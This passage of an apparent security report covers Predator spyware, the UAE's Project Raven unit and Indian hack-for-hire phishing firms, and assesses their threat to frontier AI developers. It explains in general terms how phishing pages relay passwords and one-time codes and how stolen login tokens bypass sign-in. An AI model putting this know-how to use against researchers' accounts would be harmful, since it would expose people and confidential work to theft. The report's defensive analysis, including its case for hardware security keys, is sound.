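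Several hundred accounts in more than two years is a small number for a product with customers in over a dozen countries. Vögele thinks high licence costs lead operators to save Predator for valuable targets. Senior researchers at a frontier AI developer would fit that description.

### What Intellexa's staff could see

The leaked training video from mid-2023 shows a vendor's access to its customers' systems more clearly than anything in the Polish allegations against NSO. In it, an Intellexa instructor uses TeamViewer, an ordinary commercial remote-access program, to connect to a Predator system on a customer's premises. When a colleague asks whether this is a test system, the instructor answers that it is a live "customer environment". The TeamViewer window lists at least ten apparent customers under code names such as Dragon, Falcon and Phoenix.

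The instructor then spends about half an hour going through the customer's logs. The logs record an apparently failed attempt to infect a phone in Kazakhstan, including the link, the target's IP address and the phone's software versions. Amnesty attributes this system to Kazakhstan, partly because the logs contain web addresses that imitate Kazakh news sites.

Amnesty International concludes that staff could also reach the customer's control panel and the storage that held stolen messages and photos. The evidence is less direct. The video shows the control panel's login page with a username already filled in, on a computer inside the customer's private network, but it does not show an employee logging in or reading anyone's messages. Amnesty cautions that Intellexa may not have had such access to every customer, or at all times.

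Although some remote access is necessary for repairs, as it was at NSO, the instructor was using this connection to train staff, and nothing in the video indicates that the customer had approved it. Haaretz, one of the media partners, asked Intellexa whether customers had agreed to such access. Dilian's lawyer didn't answer the question, replying instead that Dilian had "not committed any crime nor operated any cyber system in Greece or anywhere else".

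Like NSO's customers, Predator's customers therefore risk revealing their targets to the vendor. They also risk a leak from Intellexa, which failed to keep even its own training videos secret.

### The Greek convictions

Greece has gone further than any other European country in prosecuting people over spyware. Thanasis Koukakis, an investigative journalist, was targeted with Predator in 2020 and 2021. Other Greek targets included politicians and businesspeople.

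On 26 February 2026 a Greek court convicted Dilian and three other people over the use of Predator. Their offences were illegal access to computer systems and breaches of data protection and telecommunications secrecy. *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware* (Rijtano, 2026) calls this the first criminal conviction of its kind in Europe. The four face up to eight years in prison, but their sentences are suspended until the courts hear their appeals.

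The authorities have not identified who ordered the surveillance. Dilian has since claimed in a court document that he lawfully sold Predator to the Greek state, according to Skai.gr's *ΠΑΣΟΚ και ΣΥΡΙΖΑ ζητούν παρέμβαση της Δικαιοσύνης για τους ισχυρισμούς Ντίλιαν* (2026). He has an interest in making this claim because it would shift responsibility to the buyer. The claim is also consistent with his lawyer's statement that he never operated a system in Greece.

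In July 2026 Koukakis's lawyer, Zacharias Kesses, asked the Supreme Court to reopen the shelved part of the case, as Κοντοπούλου reported in *Νέο αίτημα στον Άρειο Πάγο για ανάσυρση από το αρχείο* (2026). Kesses alleges that evidence links Intellexa to Greece's intelligence service, according to Dnews' *Ζαχαρίας Κεσσές «NB Daily»: «Μην κάνεις μήνυση και εδώ είμαστε»* (2026). Eight victims are also suing for damages, and News.gr's *Υποκλοπές* (2026) gives 7 April 2027 as the hearing date.

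The convictions give spyware executives a reason to worry about what their customers do, but so far they have given the officials who order the spying much less reason to worry. The officers of a foreign government that attacked an AI company would be even harder to prosecute, because American courts could not reach them unless they travelled.

### What the sanctions changed

In March 2024 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Dilian, one other person and five companies in the Intellexa group. It added five more people and another company that September. The sanctions freeze any US assets these people and companies hold and bar Americans from nearly all dealings with them, which makes the sanctions stricter than the Entity List restrictions on NSO. In December 2025 the Treasury removed three of the seven people from its list but left Dilian and the companies on it.

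Recorded Future (2024) observed a significant decrease in Predator activity after the first sanctions, followed by a large amount of new infrastructure (the servers and web addresses that customers use for attacks). Activity in June 2025 was still lower than before the sanctions, according to CyberScoop's *Predator spyware activity surfaces in new places with new tricks*. Vögele found less infrastructure in 2025 than in 2024.

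The sanctions may not be the only cause. Researchers and journalists were exposing Predator's servers and customers at about the same time, which would also have forced operators to stop and rebuild. Part of the later decline may not be real, because Intellexa had begun to hide servers behind Cloudflare, an American internet services company, and to choose web addresses that reveal less about the customer. Researchers also can't determine from server counts how many phones a customer hacked.

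Intellexa kept some of its customers. In December 2025 Vögele could still see systems linked to Saudi Arabia, Kazakhstan, Angola and Mongolia communicating with servers higher up in Predator's network. Those linked to Egypt, Trinidad and Tobago, and Botswana had stopped doing so between March and June, because the customers had either stopped using Predator or moved to new servers.

Attackers also used Predator against new targets. In the summer of 2025, a human rights lawyer from Pakistan's Balochistan province received a Predator link over WhatsApp. Amnesty International's *Angola* (2026) reports that an attacker used Predator to hack a prominent Angolan journalist. Amnesty International's *Journalism under attack* (2026) finds further evidence that the system was running until 2025, but Amnesty could not conclusively identify the customer behind the attacks it investigated.

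Other governments can still buy from Intellexa, as they can from NSO, and front companies make it easier to buy quietly. But the sanctions make Intellexa a worse supplier. Vögele argues that they restrict its access to technology and technical support, which may push staff towards personal devices or informal channels and make leaks more likely. A government planning to spy on an AI company would have good reason to worry about leaks.

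The sanctions could also give Intellexa less reason to keep its customers away from American targets. NSO still hopes to do business with the United States, so it has a commercial reason to keep its customers off American phones. Intellexa has already lost nearly all lawful access to the American market and has less to lose if a customer attacks an American company.

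## Project Raven: the United Arab Emirates hires American operators

A government's officers can use rented spyware such as Pegasus or Predator without understanding how it works. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) also hired experts in such tools, paying former American intelligence staff from about 2009 to help build and run a hacking unit in Abu Dhabi under a contract code-named Raven.

Reuters exposed the unit in January 2019. Its investigation drew on interviews with nine former operatives, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2019). In September 2021, three of the unit's former managers, Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke, made a deal with American prosecutors to avoid a trial. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021) includes a long statement of facts that the three men accepted under oath. This statement is stronger evidence than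 the interviews because any of the men who publicly contradicted it would risk prosecution. But lawyers negotiated its wording, and it mainly covers 2016 to 2019.

### From CyberPoint to DarkMatter

The first employer was CyberPoint, a cybersecurity contractor in Maryland. The UAE was setting up its own version of the US National Security Agency and wanted help until the new agency could manage alone. *Prosecuting Project Raven* (Van Grack and Folio, 2021) summarises Reuters' finding that CyberPoint sent more than a dozen former American intelligence operatives. Reuters also found that the work was officially described as defensive, but new employees were told in a second briefing that its real purpose was offensive.

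CyberPoint had a licence from the US State Department, but accounts differ on what it allowed. A later lawsuit against DarkMatter, the Emirati firm that took over the work, alleges that the licence covered only defensive services. Van Grack and Folio quote terms that permitted "collection of information from communications systems inside and outside the UAE". According to the sworn statement, too, CyberPoint's team could lawfully hack for the UAE if it kept to the licence, so the licence probably did cover more than defensive services. The United States had apparently agreed to let an ally buy some American hacking expertise. One condition was that nobody would target Americans, which the UAE government also accepted in 2014.

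Between December 2015 and February 2016, the UAE moved the contract to DarkMatter. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the company did not have enough hacking expertise, so it hired CyberPoint's managers at higher pay. The managers then recruited their former colleagues by promising better pay and a larger hacking budget. The team kept working in the same building and on the same terminals.

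CyberPoint's lawyers had warned the three men that they would need a new American licence to do this work for DarkMatter, but the men never applied for one. For about two months the two companies' employees worked side by side, and DarkMatter's managers kept using CyberPoint's restricted information even though some CyberPoint staff protested.

When the operators moved from CyberPoint to DarkMatter, the UAE no longer had to work through an American company that answered to the State Department. *Opinion and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (Immergut, 2025), a ruling in the lawsuit, notes that DarkMatter was not directly subject to the same American laws as CyberPoint. The Americans who worked for DarkMatter were still subject to those laws.

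DarkMatter's founder, Faisal al-Bannai, told the Associated Press in 2018 that the company took no part in hacking. He acknowledged that it had close business ties with the Emirati government and had hired former CIA and NSA analysts, according to Daily Sabah.

### Who chose the targets and who broke in

Emirati officials decided whom to spy on. Baier received orders from a UAE government agency and reported back to it. Adams briefed the agency's leaders on operations against targets they had approved.

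The hired staff bought and adapted exploits, set up anonymous servers, broke into devices and accounts, and decrypted the stolen data where necessary. Baier oversaw tool purchases and supervised operations, while Gericke first supervised operations and then managed the whole programme for a few months. Americans led this work, but DarkMatter also recruited people from other countries.

The unit then passed the data to Emirati agencies for analysis. Emirati staff worked in the same building as the foreigners, and the Reuters story carried by Firstpost describes the unit as a mixture of Emirati security officials and former American operatives. It is less clear how many of the Emiratis could have run an intrusion without help.

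This arrangement gave the UAE more flexibility than a Pegasus licence, which lets NSO's customers attack only the phones that Pegasus supports. The Raven team could target a phone, an email account or a server, and could change its approach when one failed.

### Karma

The unit's best-known tool was Karma, which used zero-click exploits to break into iPhones through Apple's iMessage. Former operatives told Reuters, in a story reprinted as Dawn's *UAE used cyber super-weapon to spy on iPhones*, that an operator uploaded phone numbers or email addresses to an automated system. Karma collected photos, emails, text messages and location data. The sworn statement also lists passwords and authentication tokens, the codes that keep a device logged in to a website. Karma didn't work on Android phones and couldn't intercept calls.

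The team bought the exploit from an American company rather than finding the underlying flaw itself. It heard about the exploit in February 2016, got DarkMatter's permission in April to buy it, and made the purchase in May. Two sources told MIT Technology Review that the seller was Accuvant, according to an extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US cybersecurity company sold iPhone hacking tools to UAE spies* (2021).

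As delivered, the exploit was of little use for spying. It gave access to the victim's phone but collected no data by itself, it showed a notification on the screen, and the target or Apple might have been able to trace the attack to its sender. The team had to fix these problems themselves, whereas a spyware vendor would have done so for its customer. They modified the exploit, added malware to collect the data, built a control screen that they called "Karmageddon", and routed the attacks and the stolen data through anonymising services.

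DarkMatter paid about $750,000 for the exploit according to the sworn statement, but more than $1.3 million according to MIT Technology Review. The U.S. Department of Justice's criminal charges probably explain the difference. They describe a deal worth about $750,000 for this exploit "and other computer exploits", followed by transfers of about $1.3 million, so the larger figure may include further purchases.

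Even $1.3 million is far less than NSO's standard European price for Pegasus, and the UAE used Karma on hundreds of targets. But the comparison leaves out the salaries of the people who turned the exploit into a working system and the cost of the malware and servers.

In September 2016 Apple patched flaws in the iPhone's operating system, which made the first exploit less effective. The lawsuit alleges that Baier bought a second zero-click exploit from an American company about a month later, an allegation Immergut accepted for the purposes of her ruling. 9to5Mac reports that the UAE used Karma in 2016 and 2017, until an Apple update blocked it.

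The seller supplied the same iMessage exploit to several other customers at the same time as the UAE, according to a Technology Express repost of the MIT Technology Review article. Each additional customer made it more likely that somebody would notice an attack and that Apple would learn of the flaw.

### Targets in the UAE, abroad and in the United States

Van Grack and Folio write that the unit first targeted members of Islamic State and later foreign governments, reporters and human rights activists. Karma's targets included the Emir of Qatar and the Yemeni Nobel Peace Prize winner Tawakkol Karman. A summary on Karman's website also names Mehmet Şimşek, a former deputy prime minister of Turkey, and Oman's head of foreign affairs. According to CPJ, at least four journalists were under surveillance.

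Karma was only part of the operation. According to the sworn statement, the unit's services gave access to data from thousands of targets around the world. Once the team had a victim's password or token, it often logged in to email, cloud storage and social media accounts without an exploit and copied what it wanted.

This is the most worrying part of the case for an AI company, because an attacker who gets into an employee's account may be able to read shared research documents. Even a hardware security key might not help, since a stolen token may let the attacker skip the login, depending on how the company's systems check the token.

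The unit relied heavily on American companies. It used false or fraudulently obtained identities to create hundreds of accounts with them and to rent servers. It paid for much of this infrastructure in Bitcoin, which it passed through "tumblers", services that mix different people's coins to hide where they came from.

The statement also says that the unit took information from accounts, servers and computers operated by an American company that is evidently Apple. The team may have done this simply by opening individual customers' accounts, since the same passage describes the theft of login details and tokens that Apple had issued. The wording could also describe a break-in to Apple's own network. A thief of model weights would have to reach a company's best-protected systems, which is much harder than getting into a customer's account.

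Van Grack and Folio report that, despite the ban on targeting Americans, the unit collected communications of several US citizens, including emails of Michelle Obama, then First Lady. At least one former member said this happened while CyberPoint was still in charge. Some staff raised concerns and helped write rules for handling Americans' data, but the unit did not always follow those rules.

In the lawsuit, the three men said that the later unit under DarkMatter had a policy of leaving devices in the United States alone, though Baier admitted at least one "inadvertent collection" from such a device. Immergut gave the claim about the policy little weight because the defendants produced no document to support it. She also noted that the unit could have followed such a policy only if it knew where its targets' phones were. The only people enforcing the policy were those who might want to break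 it, as with NSO's block on American numbers.

American operators could still be a problem for a government that wanted to steal from an American AI company. Some of the Raven team left when DarkMatter took over, and others talked to journalists or cooperated with investigators. Van Grack and Folio write that disgruntled employees, campaigners and reporters began to reveal the project as early as 2017. A direct order to attack an American company would probably have led more of the staff to quit, or some of them to go to the FBI. A government could reduce this risk by hiring elsewhere, as DarkMatter partly did.

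### The agreement with prosecutors

Prosecutors charged the three men with conspiring to provide military services to foreigners without a licence, and with conspiring to commit computer fraud and fraud with stolen login details. Under the agreement, the Justice Department would drop both charges after three years, in September 2024, for each man who kept to the terms.

Baier agreed to pay $750,000, Adams $600,000 and Gericke $335,000. Prosecutors based these sums on what the men had earned at DarkMatter and its successors, so the UAE evidently paid hundreds of thousands of dollars for a manager with this experience. The men had to cooperate with the FBI and, during the three years, needed permission for any job that involved hacking. They also promised never again to hold an American security clearance or work for the UAE's security services and their hacking contractors.

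Van Grack and Folio, who had both worked at the Justice Department, call the terms extraordinarily forgiving, given that the men had received explicit warnings. They think the department agreed to them because it would have been hard to prove that the men knew they were breaking the law. Similar work had gone on under CyberPoint's licence, and many other Americans had done it without facing charges. They also note that this was the first time the department had charged hacking as a violation of arms export rules, and they expected it to treat the next offenders more harshly.

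Later that September the House intelligence committee approved a bill to restrict such careers. Former intelligence staff would have to wait 30 months before taking certain jobs, and then report every year on any work for foreign governments. A rule like this could make recruitment slower and easier to detect, but it would not affect experienced hackers from other countries.

### Loujain al-Hathloul's lawsuit

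Loujain al-Hathloul is a Saudi activist who campaigned against her country's ban on women driving. She says that Emirati police arrested her in March 2018 and sent her to Saudi Arabia, where interrogators tortured her and mentioned details of her private communications. She learned from Reuters in late 2019 that the unit had targeted her under the code name "Purple Sword". In December 2021 she sued DarkMatter and the three Americans in a federal court in Oregon.

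Judge Karin Immergut dismissed the first version of the case because she did not think DarkMatter had aimed its actions at the United States, according to Courthouse News. Al-Hathloul's lawyers then alleged that she had taken her iPhone to a conference in Washington in late 2017, and that the unit had stolen data from it while she was there. They also gave more detail about the unit's purchases of American exploits and anonymising services.

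The judge found that sufficient, and in August 2025 she allowed the claims under the federal hacking law to proceed. She dismissed a separate claim that the three men had committed a crime against humanity, because she thought recognising it would raise serious foreign policy concerns. EFF, a digital rights group that represents al-Hathloul, says no similar human rights case had got so far under the hacking law.

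At this stage the judge had to assume that the allegations were true, so the ruling does not establish that anyone hacked al-Hathloul's phone. In its answer that October, DarkMatter Group (2025) admitted that it had employed Baier, Adams and Gericke but denied hacking her. She would still have to prove her allegations at trial.

Like WhatsApp, an American AI company suing a foreign contractor would find it easier than al-Hathloul did to show that the attack was aimed at the United States. But more than five years passed between her arrest and the first amended complaint, and another two before the court let the case go ahead, by which time stolen research would long since be out of date.

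### What the UAE kept

The UAE had paid for training as well as operations, and by the end of 2015 CyberPoint had spent about six years training and supporting an Emirati agency. Yet when DarkMatter took over, it had to hire the same Americans to do the work. The sworn statement describes a weakness of DarkMatter, and the agency may have had capable officers of its own. But if the agency could already do the work alone, it would have had little reason to pay the Americans even more to stay.

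The unit still relied on outside suppliers for exploits. It had bought its original exploit abroad, and after Apple's update in September 2016 it bought a replacement abroad too. The UAE was probably also renting spyware at the time, since Citizen Lab's *The Million Dollar Dissident* (2016) identifies its government as the likely operator in a Pegasus attack on Ahmed Mansoor, an Emirati activist.

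Some of the skills and tools the Americans brought would have stayed useful longer than any exploit. By late 2019, Emirati staff had worked beside foreign specialists for about a decade. They had seen how to choose a way into a target's accounts, hide the ownership of a server and handle large amounts of stolen data. DarkMatter also had the software the team had built around the two iMessage exploits, and parts of that software might have worked with a new exploit. The UAE therefore probably kept much of what it had gained, but it may not have been able to use it unaided.

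There is little evidence about DarkMatter's successor firms. The 2021 agreement required the three men to resign from any work for these firms or for the UAE's security services within 60 days, but the published version blacks out the firms' names. American prosecutors evidently thought the successors were still active enough to matter. The lifetime ban might mean that they also thought the UAE still needed people like these three, though it could equally have been a punishment. The account of the unit's operations ends in November 2019, so it doesn't cover what the successors could do after that.

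It is also unclear whether the UAE ever had to manage without foreigners. DarkMatter recruited from around the world, and a rich state can replace a departing American with a specialist from another country. Project Raven therefore shows that a state with money can buy a working hacking unit within a few months when an experienced team is available to hire. It is much weaker evidence that the state's own people then acquire the skill. Whether the operators are foreign or local may not matter to a frontier AI developer as long as the UAE, or a state like it, can keep hiring.

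## Indian hack-for-hire firms: stealing mailboxes by phishing

A client of a hack-for-hire firm doesn't need the staff, servers and exploits that the UAE paid for in Project Raven. The best-documented firms are in India and have worked mainly by phishing, sending messages that trick people into giving away their passwords. Most of their known clients are private investigators acting for companies, lawyers or rich individuals, but the first of the firms reportedly learned the trade by hacking for Indian intelligence agencies.

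### Appin and the firms that followed it

Appin began in New Delhi in 2003, teaching students to program. Two brothers, Rajat and Anuj Khare, soon took charge. According to Reuters' *How An Indian Startup Hacked The World* (2023), a subsidiary later set up a team to break into computers and email accounts for Indian officials. Former insiders said that Appin also sold one agency material it had stolen for another, and that several agencies cancelled their contracts when they found out. Appin then turned to private clients abroad.

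Reuters worked from thousands of Appin's emails, along with presentations, financial records and instant messages. Fifteen people, including former Appin hackers and detectives who had hired them, confirmed to Reuters that the messages were authentic. The American security company SentinelOne found no sign that anyone had altered the material. It concluded with high confidence that the data came from inside Appin's security arm, according to *Elephant Hunting*, Red Sky Alliance's repost of its analysis.

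Rajat Khare's lawyers say that he never operated or supported an illegal hack-for-hire business and that under him Appin taught cyber-defence. They say he left partly because rogue actors were misusing the company's name. They also say that a 2010 presentation in which Appin boasts of hacking businessmen was forged or doctored, and they point out that no authority has charged him with hacking.

A group calling itself the Association of Appin Training Centers sued Reuters in Delhi before the article came out, accusing the news agency of damaging the reputations of schools and students. On 4 December 2023, less than three weeks after publication, the court ordered Reuters to take the article down. According to The Wire, the judge considered the article "indicative of defamation" at first sight. SentinelOne removed *Elephant Hunting* from its website later that month, citing a pending court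 order, but said it stood by its findings.

The same court lifted the order on 3 October 2024 because the association had not made even a preliminary case for interfering with the journalism. Neither order settled whether the article was accurate. Reuters (2024) restored the article, but the lawsuit was still pending. According to Techdirt's *A Win For Press Freedom*, the restored version states that nothing suggests genuine students of the training centres took part in hacking.

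Appin had largely vanished from the internet long before this. In 2013 the Norwegian security firm Norman Shark publicly linked it to a break-in at the telecoms company Telenor, where hackers had stolen as many as 66,000 emails from the chief executive, two assistants and a senior lawyer. Appin denied wrongdoing. By then some of its staff had left to found competitors.

Sumit Gupta registered BellTroX in May 2013, when he was 24, and CyberRoot appeared within a few months of it. Reuters' *How mercenary hackers sway litigation battles* (2022) reports that Appin, BellTroX and CyberRoot shared staff and computer infrastructure. Former employees compared BellTroX's office to a call centre. Dozens of people worked there by 2016, some for as little as $370 a month.

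Gupta told Reuters in 2020 that he was not a spy and only gave detectives technical support, though he said this could include "downloading mailboxes". CyberRoot says it has never done anything illegal, but in 2022 Meta identified it as a mercenary spy company that used fake accounts to get people to click malicious links. That year Google linked hack-for-hire activity to another Indian firm, Rebsec Solutions. Its founder had worked for Appin and BellTroX but denies any part in hacking.

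### How a job works

The client usually goes to a private investigator, who passes the order to the hackers. Investigators who hired Appin logged in to a website, once called My Commando, where they named their targets and followed the hackers' progress. Reuters reviewed more than a year of the site's logs, which record 70 clients and hundreds of targets.

A client can supply details that the hackers would struggle to find. One My Commando user, who called himself Jim H, ordered an attack on Kristi Rogers, a security company executive whose husband chaired the US House Intelligence Committee. He suggested sending her an invitation to a Rotary Club event or a gala dinner. Appin soon reported that it had broken into her company's network, but Reuters could not verify whether the hackers reached her account.

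Citizen Lab's *Dark Basin* (2020) found signs of similar briefing in the work of a hack-for-hire group. The researchers called the group Dark Basin and linked it with high confidence to BellTroX. Its hackers posed as their targets' friends and colleagues, and they knew who had informal authority over whom. Citizen Lab concluded that someone had probably told them whom to approach and what kind of message each person might answer.

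The hackers then start sending emails. In January 2016, American campaigners met privately to discuss how to hold ExxonMobil accountable for climate change. About a month later, one of them, Kert Davies, received a message that looked like a Facebook notification and read "Kert, you have 5 poke". He clicked some of the links in this and similar messages before he became suspicious, according to *They wanted to hold Exxon accountable. Then they got hacked* (Beaumont, 2026).

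Other messages were much more convincing. Some campaigners received fake news alerts about ExxonMobil, or emails in a colleague's name that mentioned confidential documents. When one message failed, the hackers sent another on a different subject. Some valuable targets received more than a hundred messages. The hackers also wrote to campaigners' relatives, including at least one target's young child.

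The link in such an email opens a fake login page, which may imitate Gmail or a service that the target's organisation uses. Its web address often starts with the real service's name, even though the hackers control the site. The hackers receive whatever the target types and use it to log in to the real account. Dark Basin logged in through commercial VPNs, which hide a user's location.

At the end of a job, Appin told clients where to download the stolen data. Gupta sent one American client screenshots and passwords. A stolen mailbox can also help with the next attack. Dark Basin used at least one stolen internal email as bait for other people.

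### Prices, scale and success

Published figures on the trade come from very different kinds of evidence. The least reliable is probably a hacker's own account. Tej Singh Rathore told reporters for The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that he had broken into more than 500 email accounts (*Inside the global hack-for-hire industry*, 2022). He thought they were British investigators looking to hire hackers, so he had a reason to exaggerate.

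| What the figure measures | Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Appin's price for one mailbox, 2012 | About $3,000 | A German detective who told Reuters what he had paid |
| Appin's monthly fee for spying on the Dominican elite, 2011 | $5,000 to $10,000 | The newspaper publisher who hired Appin, speaking to Reuters |
| BellTroX's price for one account | A few thousand dollars; up to $20,000 for "priority" targets | A former BellTroX executive, speaking to Reuters |
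| Emails that Indian hackers sent, 2013 to 2020 | More than 80,000, to 13,000 targets | Records that two email services gave to Reuters |
| Dark Basin's phishing links | 27,591 | Links that the Citizen Lab collected over 16 months |
| Accounts one hacker entered | More than 500 | Rathore's claim to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism |

The BellTroX executive split from Gupta in 2013, so his prices may be out of date. Even so, NSO's standard European price of about $7 million would have paid for 350 accounts at BellTroX's highest rate. But a stolen mailbox contains only what passed through one account, which is far less than Pegasus can collect from a phone.

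Middlemen may charge far more than the hackers do. Tobin reports in *Israeli private eye arrested in London over alleged hacking for US firm* that American lawyers told a London court a Washington lobbying firm had paid about $20 million to a company owned by Amit Forlit, an Israeli private investigator. The payment is an allegation, and no public evidence shows how much of the money reached any hackers.

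The email records are the best evidence of the trade's size. Six groups of experts, including teams at Google, Microsoft and LinkedIn, checked the records against their own data and confirmed that the records showed Indian hack-for-hire activity. Each target received about six emails on average. The true figure is probably higher, because the hackers may have used other email services.

The Citizen Lab counted links, and one person could receive many. Dark Basin disguised the links with software that numbered them in sequence, so the researchers could find them by running a script through the numbers. Google has said that hackers linked to Appin targeted tens of thousands of accounts on its service over a decade.

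None of these sources gives a success rate. The Citizen Lab read logs that Dark Basin had left publicly accessible on its phishing sites, and concluded that single messages often failed but persistence got the group into some accounts. Reuters found at least 11 groups of victims whose emails leaked or appeared as evidence in court, but WeWork said it had blocked the attempts on its executives.

Reuters counted at least 75 companies in the United States and Europe among the targets, along with about 1,000 lawyers at 108 law firms. A client interested in an AI developer could therefore also hire a firm to break into the mailboxes of the developer's outside lawyers, who may hold some of the same confidential documents and protect them less well.

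### Which governments were clients

The evidence is strongest for India's own intelligence services. Two former Appin executives, a former Appin hacker and a former senior Indian intelligence official told Reuters that the company worked for the Research & Analysis Wing, which spies abroad, and the domestic Intelligence Bureau. Reuters also saw stolen passwords and keystroke logs from Pakistani officials, which fit that account. A former American security official said the US National Security Agency began watching Appin around 2009 after seeing it hack important Pakistanis. Neither Indian agency replied to Reuters.

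There is much less evidence about other Indian bodies. Appin told prospective customers in 2009 that it served the military, the Home Ministry and the Central Bureau of Investigation, but it had an obvious reason to claim impressive clients. An undated Appin memo also describes the theft of missile and radar information from Chinese military computers, though Reuters could not confirm the intrusions.

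In a more recent Indian case, hackers planted incriminating files on activists' devices. The Record's *Jailed Indian activist was targeted by state-linked hacking group, report says* describes SentinelOne's 2022 findings about the group. The anthropologist Alpa Shah argues that the files probably arrived through hack-for-hire infrastructure, but her *Did hacker for hire mercenary gangs target Bhima Koregaon 16* leaves open whether the police, another part of government or someone else was responsible.

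The evidence that Gulf governments have hired hack-for-hire firms is weak. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's allegation that Qatar was a client rests on one former employee and a database attributed to one Indian hacker. Google's *Countering hack-for-hire groups* lists web domains of a hack-for-hire group in the UAE, and SC Media's *Hack-and-leak for hire being sold as litigation assistance* reports that businesses in Gulf states sell stolen emails to people involved in lawsuits. These two sources show that there are sellers in the region, but neither identifies a Gulf government as a buyer.

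The clearest recent evidence that governments buy this kind of work comes from American charges against contractors for China, though China is not a mid-tier state. In March 2025 prosecutors charged 12 Chinese nationals, including mercenary hackers and law enforcement officers (Tucker and Kang, 2025, *12 Chinese hackers and officials charged by U.S. prosecutors*). One contractor, i-Soon, boasted of an arsenal of zero-days. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, it also relied on phishing emails and gave its staff a list of rules for writing them.

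The known client lists may understate government business. A state can hire hackers through a private detective, and the hackers' records would then show only the detective. Reuters never identified the client Jim H, whose targets included a Rwandan dissident and the wife of a wealthy Russian.

### Prosecutions of the middlemen

American prosecutors have mostly caught the private investigators who hired the hackers. Two men who had hired Gupta to spy on a competitor of the diet-shake distributor ViSalus pleaded guilty to computer crimes after FBI raids in 2015. Prosecutors also charged Gupta in the case but never caught him.

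Steven Santarpia, a private detective on Long Island, received probation in 2020 for the theft of emails from a member of the Shinnecock Indian Nation. He said in an affidavit that he had hired Appin to steal them. His client, a tribal official, had earlier pleaded guilty to a single misdemeanour, according to Newsday.

Aviram Azari, a former Israeli policeman, received a much heavier sentence, 80 months in prison according to Deibert's *Jail Time for Private Detective*. The FBI had arrested him in 2019, and he pleaded guilty to wire fraud, identity theft and hacking-related charges. Deibert calls him a key figure in the operation that the Citizen Lab had exposed, and four people familiar with the case told Reuters that he had used BellTroX. Azari's lawyer said the prosecution concerned Azari's work for Wirecard, a German payments company that collapsed in 2020. Hackers had targeted journalists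 and investors who doubted Wirecard's accounts, some of them almost daily for months.

The case against Forlit is still open. British authorities arrested him at Heathrow Airport in April 2024. A judge threw out the first extradition request on a technicality, but a ruling a year later went against him, and the High Court refused him permission to appeal in March 2026 (DeSmog, *UK Court Paves Way for Alleged Exxon Hacker-for-Hire's Extradition to U.S*, 2026). According to Michigan Public (2025), the American indictment alleges that a Washington lobbying firm commissioned the hacking while working for a large Texan oil and gas company, and a prosecutor said the aim was to discredit people involved in climate lawsuits.

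Forlit reached New York in April. He faces up to 45 years in prison on three charges, according to SEJ's *Suspect in Hacking of Climate Activists Is Extradited to New York*. He has pleaded not guilty and in October was awaiting trial with an ankle monitor, according to SEJ's *The Israeli Private Eye at the Heart of a Climate Hacking Scandal* (2026).

Nobody has proved who the ultimate client was, and the Citizen Lab found no strong evidence about who had paid. Forlit's lawyers have said that Exxon and one of its lobbying firms were involved (Clark, 2026, *Accused hacker of climate activists extradited to US for trial*). Exxon has said it had "no knowledge of, or involvement in, the hacking activities" (quoted in TechBeacon's *Dark Basin*).

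Amit Forlit's trial may reveal more. Inner City Press' *On Hacker Amit Forlit Linked to Exxon US Gets Discovery Extension* (2026) reports that prosecutors hold 1.5 million documents and that one prosecutor told the judge there were "individuals above Mr. Forlit". The prosecutor would not comment on whether the government would charge anyone else.

These cases would not greatly worry a government that wanted an AI researcher's emails. It would have at least one middleman between itself and the hackers, and its officers could stay in their own country. The alleged hacking ring in the Forlit case operated from 2012 to 2019, so any verdict will come at least seven years after the ring stopped. Norway and Switzerland closed their investigations of Appin without a prosecution.

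Secrecy would be a bigger worry for a government client. Middlemen have confessed to prosecutors and talked to reporters, and Appin kept logs that list many clients under their real names. BellTroX employees used their own CVs to test Dark Basin's links. A government could hire the hackers under a false name but couldn't make them careful.

### Why the firms didn't need zero-days

An attacker who has the right password doesn't need to exploit a software flaw. Apple's updates stopped FORCEDENTRY and the UAE's Karma tool, but no update can stop a person from typing a password into a fake login page. A failed phishing email also costs almost nothing, while a failed zero-day attack may cost the attacker an exploit worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. The hackers could therefore keep sending emails until they caught a target who was tired or in a hurry.

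Phishing also works against technology companies. In the summer of 2022, a criminal group called Scattered Spider used text-message phishing to break into at least a dozen major ones, according to Krebs on Security's *A Little Sunshine*. A senior member of the group pleaded guilty in April 2026.

Many companies ask for a second proof of identity, such as a six-digit code from the employee's phone. This makes a stolen password less useful, but hackers can collect the code through a fake login page too, then enter it on the real site before it expires. The real site accepts the code because it isn't tied to the page where the employee typed it.

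A hardware security key removes that weakness. When an employee registers the key with a website, the key creates a pair of linked numbers for that site. The site stores the public number, and the secret one stays inside the key. At each login, the site sends a new random challenge, which the key signs with the secret number. The site then checks the signature against the public number.

The browser also sends the key the domain of the site it is connected to. On a false page this is the hackers' domain, even if the employee believes the page is real. The key has no matching pair for that domain, so it produces no signature that the real site would accept. Because the secret number never leaves the key, the hackers can't copy it or talk the employee into reading it out.

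Google recommends its Advanced Protection programme to people at high risk. The programme requires a security key or a passkey, which works the same way but can be built into a phone or computer. If an AI company requires one of these for every work account and doesn't allow passwords and codes as a fallback, phishing, the main method of BellTroX and its competitors, should fail against those accounts. Fallbacks matter because hackers can target the weakest login the company still accepts, including its procedure for employees who lose a key.

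The company has much less control over employees' personal accounts, which Dark Basin attacked as well as work accounts. An engineer who forwards a document to a private address, or discusses work with a friend at another company, puts that information outside the employer's protection. Hackers can also get information without a login. Appin used fake job offers and an invented journalist as bait, and an engineer might tell a fake recruiter something useful about a training method.

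Malware can also get around the key, because a program running on an employee's computer can read whatever the employee opens after logging in. Appin's tools included malicious code as well as fake websites. Malware may also steal login tokens, as Project Raven's operators did. In April 2026, Krebs on Security reported that hackers linked to Russian military intelligence were stealing Microsoft Office tokens through routers. Russia is a far more capable attacker than BellTroX, but a token is useful to anyone who obtains it. Companies can make tokens expire quickly or tie them to one device, but neither measure stops a hacker who is working from the employee's computer.

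## Exploits resold: Trenchant, Operation Zero and the Coruna kit

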